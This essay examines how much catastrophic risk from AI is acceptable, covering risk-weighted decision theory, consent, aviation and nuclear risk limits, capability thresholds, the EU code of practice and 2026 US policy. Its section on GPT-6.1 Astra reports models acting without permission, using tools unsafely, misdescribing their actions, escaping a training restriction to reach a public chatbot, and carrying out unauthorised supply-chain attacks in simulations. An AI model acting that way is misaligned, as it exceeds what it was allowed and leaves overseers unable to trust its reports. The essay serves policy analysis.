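Suppose a donation to prevent extinction raises the chance of the long, happy future by 3 in 10 billion. Because humanity might survive in a terrible state, the donation also raises the chance of the long, miserable future by 1 in 10 billion. Expected utility theory favours the donation, since the extra chance of happiness is three times the extra chance of misery.

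A cautious donor might use r(p) = p^1.5, which makes her about as cautious as a birdwatcher who would accept a guaranteed 35 new species instead of a coin toss for 100 or none. She already gives very little weight to the unlikely happy future, and the donation raises that weight by only about 0.00045 billionths. It raises the weight of the miserable future by about 0.15 billionths, over 300 times as much. By her own standard, she would do better to support a charity that worked for a painless end to humanity.

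Pettigrew states this result for powers above 1.5, but the same formula gives it for any power above about 1.08. A birdwatcher with a power of about 1.08 is close to risk-neutral and would accept no less than a guarantee of 47 species.

Pettigrew says the numbers are speculative, and the result depends on them. If the miserable future were only a thousandth as bad as the happy one is good, the same donor would support human survival. The abstract of the published paper presents the argument as a challenge to *longtermism*, which it describes as the view that people should devote many of their resources to making a long, happy future more likely. Pettigrew doesn't recommend extinction, and in a later version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he remains agnostic about what to conclude.

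Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that even someone desperate to avoid a miserable future should try to prevent its causes, such as permanent totalitarian rule, because that would make a good future more likely instead of ruling out any future. They also doubt that anyone could bring about a peaceful extinction, since every person would have to agree not to have children. Violent methods could fail and leave the survivors in the misery they were meant to prevent.

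Mogensen objects that some of the people whose risk attitudes Pettigrew wants to respect may never be born. Respecting a person's attitude to risk means evaluating a gamble from her point of view. If she is never born in some of the outcomes, she has no level of welfare in them, so her risk-weighted expected welfare is undefined. Some philosophers would count her welfare in those outcomes as zero, but Mogensen finds this as incredible as giving a non-existent person a height. On his view, respect for other people's risk attitudes may be largely irrelevant to the far future.

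Choices can also change future people's attitudes to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her settled thirties. The first would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up bold enough to prefer the gamble. If she judges her choice by the risk attitude of the child she has, she will always conclude that she should have had the other.

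Developers still have a duty to consider people who are already alive. These people are the ones a disaster would kill, and developers can find out something about their attitudes.

### Consent and vetoes

Häggström sees a problem, which he takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, with requiring informed consent for large engineering projects. He at first finds it plausible that developers should need people's consent before putting lives at risk, just as doctors normally need a patient's informed consent before operating. But if everybody has a veto, hardly any project that affects many people can go ahead. If some people don't have one, they can't opt out, and Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call this informed consent.

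A universal veto would be very strict. If a new factory needed the agreement of 1,000 villagers, and each independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree is about 1 in 23,000 (0.99^1000). If only one person in a million refused to accept an AI system, about 8,000 people worldwide would still veto it. Häggström recognises that such a rule would have stopped the technological progress that made people richer.

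He therefore asks for collective democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He wrote in 2025 that neither condition held. He thinks companies would need this consent even if they could rule out a catastrophe, because AI is likely to transform work and the rest of society.

A simple majority might not be enough. Five of Pettigrew's eight climbers want to go on, so a majority vote would send the whole group on. If going on required a two-thirds majority, they would turn back, because five out of eight is only 62.5%. A two-thirds rule would still let a government build nuclear reactors when the vast majority wanted them, so it fits both of Pettigrew's judgements, and nobody has to calculate a collective risk function.

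But voters in one country can't consent for the rest of the world. A vote also mixes people's risk tolerance with their beliefs about how likely catastrophe is. The four people in the example at the start would vote three to one to stop. If research persuaded them all that the chance of catastrophe was 1%, the vote would be tied, and the remaining disagreement would be about what risk is acceptable.

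### The people a refusal would harm

Refusing a technology also leaves people exposed to risks they didn't choose. Jones suggests that AI might cure cancer and heart disease. If it could, patients who died waiting for those cures would have as much reason as anyone to object that they weren't consulted.

Suppose a new medicine would save 1,000 patients, but making it would give each of the 100,000 people who live near the factory a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. On average, 100 of them would die. If one neighbour vetoed the factory, 1,000 patients would die instead of about 100 neighbours.

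Many people think it is worse to impose a risk on someone than to fail to rescue someone else from a disease. That is a good reason not to count the two kinds of death equally. But anyone who wants to stop this factory has to think that a death it causes is at least ten times as bad as a death it could have prevented. If people didn't know whether they would be patients or neighbours, almost all of them would probably agree to the factory, because it would make each of them safer.

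With AI, people do know something about which group they are in. Extinction would kill everyone, but Bostrom's calculations set a much higher limit on acceptable risk for the old and the sick. Buchak's advice to be cautious on behalf of others doesn't settle this conflict. For a healthy 20-year-old, the cautious choice is to wait. But a woman who will die within a year without a new treatment faces her worst outcome if everyone waits, so she could want the developers to go ahead even if she is very cautious. She might still want them to wait for the sake of her children, who could lose most of their lives if the launch went wrong.

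## How AI safety policy now sets acceptable risk

Regulators of reactors and aircraft had to act before philosophers agreed on whose risk tolerance should count. In practice, someone estimates the risk, someone sets a limit, and someone decides whether the estimate is within it. Risk tolerance should affect only the limit, but it can also affect the other two steps. An engineer who can't tell whether a valve fails once in 1,000 years or once in 10,000 may report the figure that gets the plant approved, and an inspector may pass a plant that narrowly misses the limit.

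A nuclear operator may estimate its own risks, but a regulator sets the limit. AI developers mostly do all three jobs themselves.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how other industries set limits and what developers of the most advanced AI could learn from them. The first two rows below come from its examples, and the third comes from *Affirmative safety* (2024), which proposes making AI developers prove that their systems are safe.

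| | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | The death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |

Much of the 100,000-fold difference between the aviation limit and the upper British one comes from their units, since the first is per flight hour and the second is per year. An aircraft that flew non-stop for a year would fly 8,760 hours, so the aviation limit would allow it about a 1 in 114,000 chance of such a failure that year, which is between the two British figures. The events also differ, since a failure in the air may kill hundreds of people.

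American regulators also limit the risk of death from reactor accidents to 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face, as a footnote in *Affirmative safety* explains. If those other risks gave a person a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying each year, reactor accidents could add at most a 1 in 2 million chance.

Many industries use two limits on risk, as the British nuclear regulator does. Operators must keep risk from exceeding the upper limit, whatever the cost. Below that limit, they must keep reducing risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

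Regulators have chosen these numbers in three main ways, according to Koessler and colleagues. Some looked at the risks people already accept, as Starr did, and a few weighed costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied another industry or country, which may be why it is so common to limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year.

Limits for accidents that kill many people at once vary much more. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances under which a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and 1 in a million is acceptable. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 100,000 times as strict at both levels. If experts in both countries agreed that the yearly chance of such an accident was 1 in 10 million, it would be acceptable under the British limit but 100 times the level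 that is unacceptable under the Swiss one. The limits cover different activities, which may explain some of this difference, but the experts would not disagree about how likely the accident was.

If researchers' estimates are roughly right, AI would probably exceed even the more lenient risk limits. The median estimate in the 2023 survey was a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Spread evenly over a century, that is about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the risk that British regulators consider unacceptable for a person living near a nuclear plant. The comparison is rough, because people might survive disempowerment and AI's benefits could be much larger than a power station's. Still, anyone who accepts both the 5% estimate and the nuclear limit has to explain why the limit for AI should be looser.

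### Thresholds based on what a model can do

AI developers usually set limits on risk using *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, rather than probabilities. For example, a developer might require stronger protection against misuse and theft before letting anyone outside the company use a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

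A capability is easier to test than a risk, but the risk also depends on conditions outside the laboratory, such as how many groups are attempting an attack. Suppose a government will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a successful biological attack. If 20 groups attempt one each year, and each has a one in a million chance of succeeding without AI, the total risk is 1 in 50,000. A model that made every group five times as likely to succeed would bring the total risk to the limit, so the capability threshold should be a fivefold improvement. If 100 groups were trying, the risk would already be at the limit without AI, and no improvement would be acceptable.

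In rough outline, Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first define a *risk threshold*, the likelihood and severity of harm it will accept, and then set capability thresholds by working out which capabilities would push the risk above it. Day to day, the company would rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the basis for deciding whether to release a model. An estimate above the risk threshold would be a reason to look again.

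Setting the limit in advance gives a company less room to persuade itself, once a model is finished, that the risk is acceptable. But it also gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each estimate one step towards the harm, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. They also think regulators have the best claim to set the limit, because the harm would fall on the public.

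American guidance lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, recommends in its AI Risk Management Framework that companies define their "risk tolerances". A company could set its tolerance high or low and still follow this advice. Koessler and colleagues point out that the framework gives companies little guidance on how to define these tolerances.

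### What developers have done since

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that risk modellers use subjective probabilities where experts can't agree on how likely a harm is. It also describes how American regulators assess medical devices by combining the chance of a malfunction, the chance that a malfunction hurts the patient and the number of patients exposed. If a device malfunctions for 1 patient in 1,000, and 1 malfunction in 100 causes harm, about ten in a million patients will be injured. The developer of a new AI model may not know any of these three numbers.

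Developers have been slow to state how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded companies' published safety policies, scored one policy 4% on setting a risk tolerance. That company promised not to tolerate certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the term, and it set no criteria for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The graders acknowledged that the science is immature but argued that the company will operate with some tolerance anyway and might as well state it.

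By April 2026, capability thresholds were still the usual method of setting acceptable risk, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Many developers had also begun to judge their models by *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to a baseline, but they didn't agree on which baseline to use.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal when companies keep releasing models. Suppose the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack is 1%, and each of ten new models raises it by 0.1 percentage points. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds very little to the risk from those already on sale, yet together the ten models double the chance of an attack. Measured against a world without any of the ten, the last model brings the total increase to one percentage point. A company could also include in its baseline the models it expects its rivals to release. Koessler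 and colleagues warn that each company might then act recklessly because it expects the others to.

### What the European code requires

The European Union has written risk acceptance into a code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, which supports its AI Act. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online copy of the final text, sets out what a company that signs the code must do:

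1. Estimate the probability and severity of each risk that could affect society as a whole.
2. Define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached.
3. Justify how those tiers keep the risk acceptable.
4. Leave a safety margin, in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail.
5. Go ahead with the model only if the risk is acceptable, and otherwise hold it back, restrict it or withdraw it until it is.

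None of these steps requires a number for the acceptable risk. The estimates can be qualitative, such as "moderate" or "critical", so two companies could use the same word for the same danger even if one meant a 1 in 100 chance and the other meant 1 in 100,000.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies set their own limits on acceptable risk but must do so in advance, so they can't simply relax the standard when a launch is due. Each company must also give its policy to the EU's AI Office and reassess the policy if a near miss suggests that the risk from its models isn't acceptable.

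artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the code is optional, since companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. Compliance with the Act is mandatory, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models and order recalls. The Commission can therefore challenge a company's judgement, although the company still sets the standard in the first place.

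### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. The model was supposed to complete complicated tasks with less human help. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had shelved the release because of the results of its own safety tests.

The tests had found three main problems, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The model sometimes continued projects without asking permission, used outside tools when it wasn't safe to, and described its actions inaccurately. It had also become more persistent with difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against the risk of unauthorised actions.

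Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described safety as involving a "trade-off" and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI itself ran the tests, set the bar, and decided that the model had missed it.

The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch for safety reasons. It is much weaker evidence of how much risk OpenAI accepts, because outsiders don't know what safety standard the model had to meet. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper didn't identify them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after a series of incidents that summer, and might have released the same model under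 less scrutiny.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor can also hide a growing risk. Suppose both exceed their instructions once in 10,000 tasks. If people trust the new model with ten times as many tasks each year, it will exceed its instructions ten times as often. As with aircraft and reactors, the risk may be acceptable under a per-task limit but not under a yearly one.

Outsiders can test models if developers give them access. In simulations, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Testers can measure how often a model misbehaves, but someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable.

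Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users. That standard doesn't address danger during development, when a model might also harm people who aren't OpenAI's customers. On 20 September, another OpenAI model that was supposed to be working offline got around a restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

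### The White House accord

The day after OpenAI's announcement, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of its text. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

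The accord contains no limit on risk. An auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", which they could be even if the company intended to accept a 10% chance of disaster. The government doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test models, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six auditors could apply six different standards.

The accord isn't a law either. The signatories said only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), notes that Trump called the approach "self-policing". A European regulator that thinks a company has misjudged its risks can take legal action, while under the accord an American auditor who thinks the same can report to the company's board.

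The companies met officials on 3 December 2026 to agree on dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies would hire their auditors by the end of that month and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before those standards were in place.

### Three reasons to refuse to slow down

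As with Aaronson and Mowshowitz, politicians' positions on slowing AI down don't reveal their risk tolerance. For example, three officials might all oppose a slowdown:

| | Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Chance if their country slows down | Reason to carry on | What might change their mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First official | 0.01% | 0.005% | The danger is tiny | Evidence of greater danger |
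| Second official | 5% | 4.9% | China would carry on anyway | An agreement that China could be seen to keep |
| Third official | 5% | 2% | The benefits are worth the extra risk | Smaller benefits |

Only the third is clearly willing to bear a large risk that a slowdown could avoid. A reporter could identify the second by asking each of them whether they would slow down if China did too. The reporter could then tell the other two apart by asking how great they think the danger is.

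In September 2026, Trump refused to slow AI development. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance, at the end of that month, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Both positions are compatible with any of the three reasons. Rivalry is clearly one of the administration's concerns, since the task force that Trump announced in October is meant to keep America the world leader in AI. But that doesn't show what chance of catastrophe he thinks is worth accepting to keep the lead, or whether he thinks there is any.

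Calls to slow down are just as ambiguous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Both kept running companies that build the technology. They may accept a fairly high risk, or they may agree with the second official that stopping alone would achieve little. The second explanation fits Amodei's essay better, because he wanted companies to coordinate their pace and countries to cooperate. However, a leading company might also benefit if its rivals had to slow down.

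*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race leads people to accept weaker safety limits for AI. It points out that Starr developed his methods during a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union and still thought that a limit should reflect what the public values. Rivalry can be a good reason to build a dangerous system if refusing would leave people in as much danger. But rivalry doesn't make the system safer, so a government that builds it for this reason should admit that it is exceeding its limit instead of raising the limit until the system passes.

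### Asking the public for a limit

Surveys could help set a limit on risk, but they seldom measure how much risk people find acceptable. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents estimated the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next decade or two. They also rated how bad that would be and said whether AI development should speed up, slow down or stop.

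Even if the researchers had used that slider to ask about acceptable risk, it would have been too coarse. It moved in steps of 1% from zero, so Ben, who would accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, would have had to choose between zero and 1%, ten times his limit. The nuclear and aviation limits are all lower than his.

Researchers could instead offer all respondents the same benefit, but tell half of them that it carries a 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe and the other half 1 in 10,000. If both halves accepted equally often, their answers would reflect something of their feelings towards AI, but a regulator couldn't use those answers to decide where to set the limit. The electric shock experiment suggests that this could well happen.

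Citizens' assemblies give members, who are chosen by lot, more time to hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society is prepared to accept for the sake of what it values. That task doesn't require members to work out why a particular AI system failed or to reach a decision urgently.

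Governments and universities have already held citizens' assemblies on AI. In 2024, the Belgian government convened a panel that met over three weekends, according to a report published by Missions Publiques. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a Swiss assembly of 40 people that met in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals. The organisers also surveyed 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. The centre's summary, *AI, good servant, bad master*, describes people who use AI heavily but worry about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy. Starr's method would wrongly count their use of AI as acceptance of those risks.

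An assembly can recommend a limit on catastrophic risk only if its organisers ask for one. Forty people are also a small sample. If 60% of the population would accept a certain risk, there is about a 7% chance that most members of a randomly chosen assembly of 40 would start out against it. The most cautious 1% of the population would have no member in about two assemblies out of three, so a government that wanted to give them extra weight, as Pettigrew suggests, would also need a survey.

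A legislature could then turn the result into law. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that the public set acceptable failure rates for high-risk uses of AI and that standards bodies turn them into technical rules. It reports that no major jurisdiction has done this. It also points out that AI is entering jobs such as emergency response, where people used to rely on instinct and there is no record of AI accidents on which to base a limit.

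Showing that a system meets such a limit takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 independent tasks without a failure. The aviation limit of one in a billion per hour would require about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can instead estimate the risk by combining the failure rates of separate parts. If an aircraft crashes only when three independent systems fail in the same hour, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of a crash is one in a billion. But if one fault can disable all three, the chance of a crash may be as high as 1 in 1,000.

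Nobody can measure the risk of human extinction from an AI system by running repeated trials, but a legislature could limit how often a model commits failures that people survive, such as exceeding its authorisation. Developers already test for this, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, so an independent tester could run a model on 3,000 tasks and compare its failure rate with a public limit. The result would be reassuring only if the test tasks resembled real ones and the model behaved the same way outside the test.
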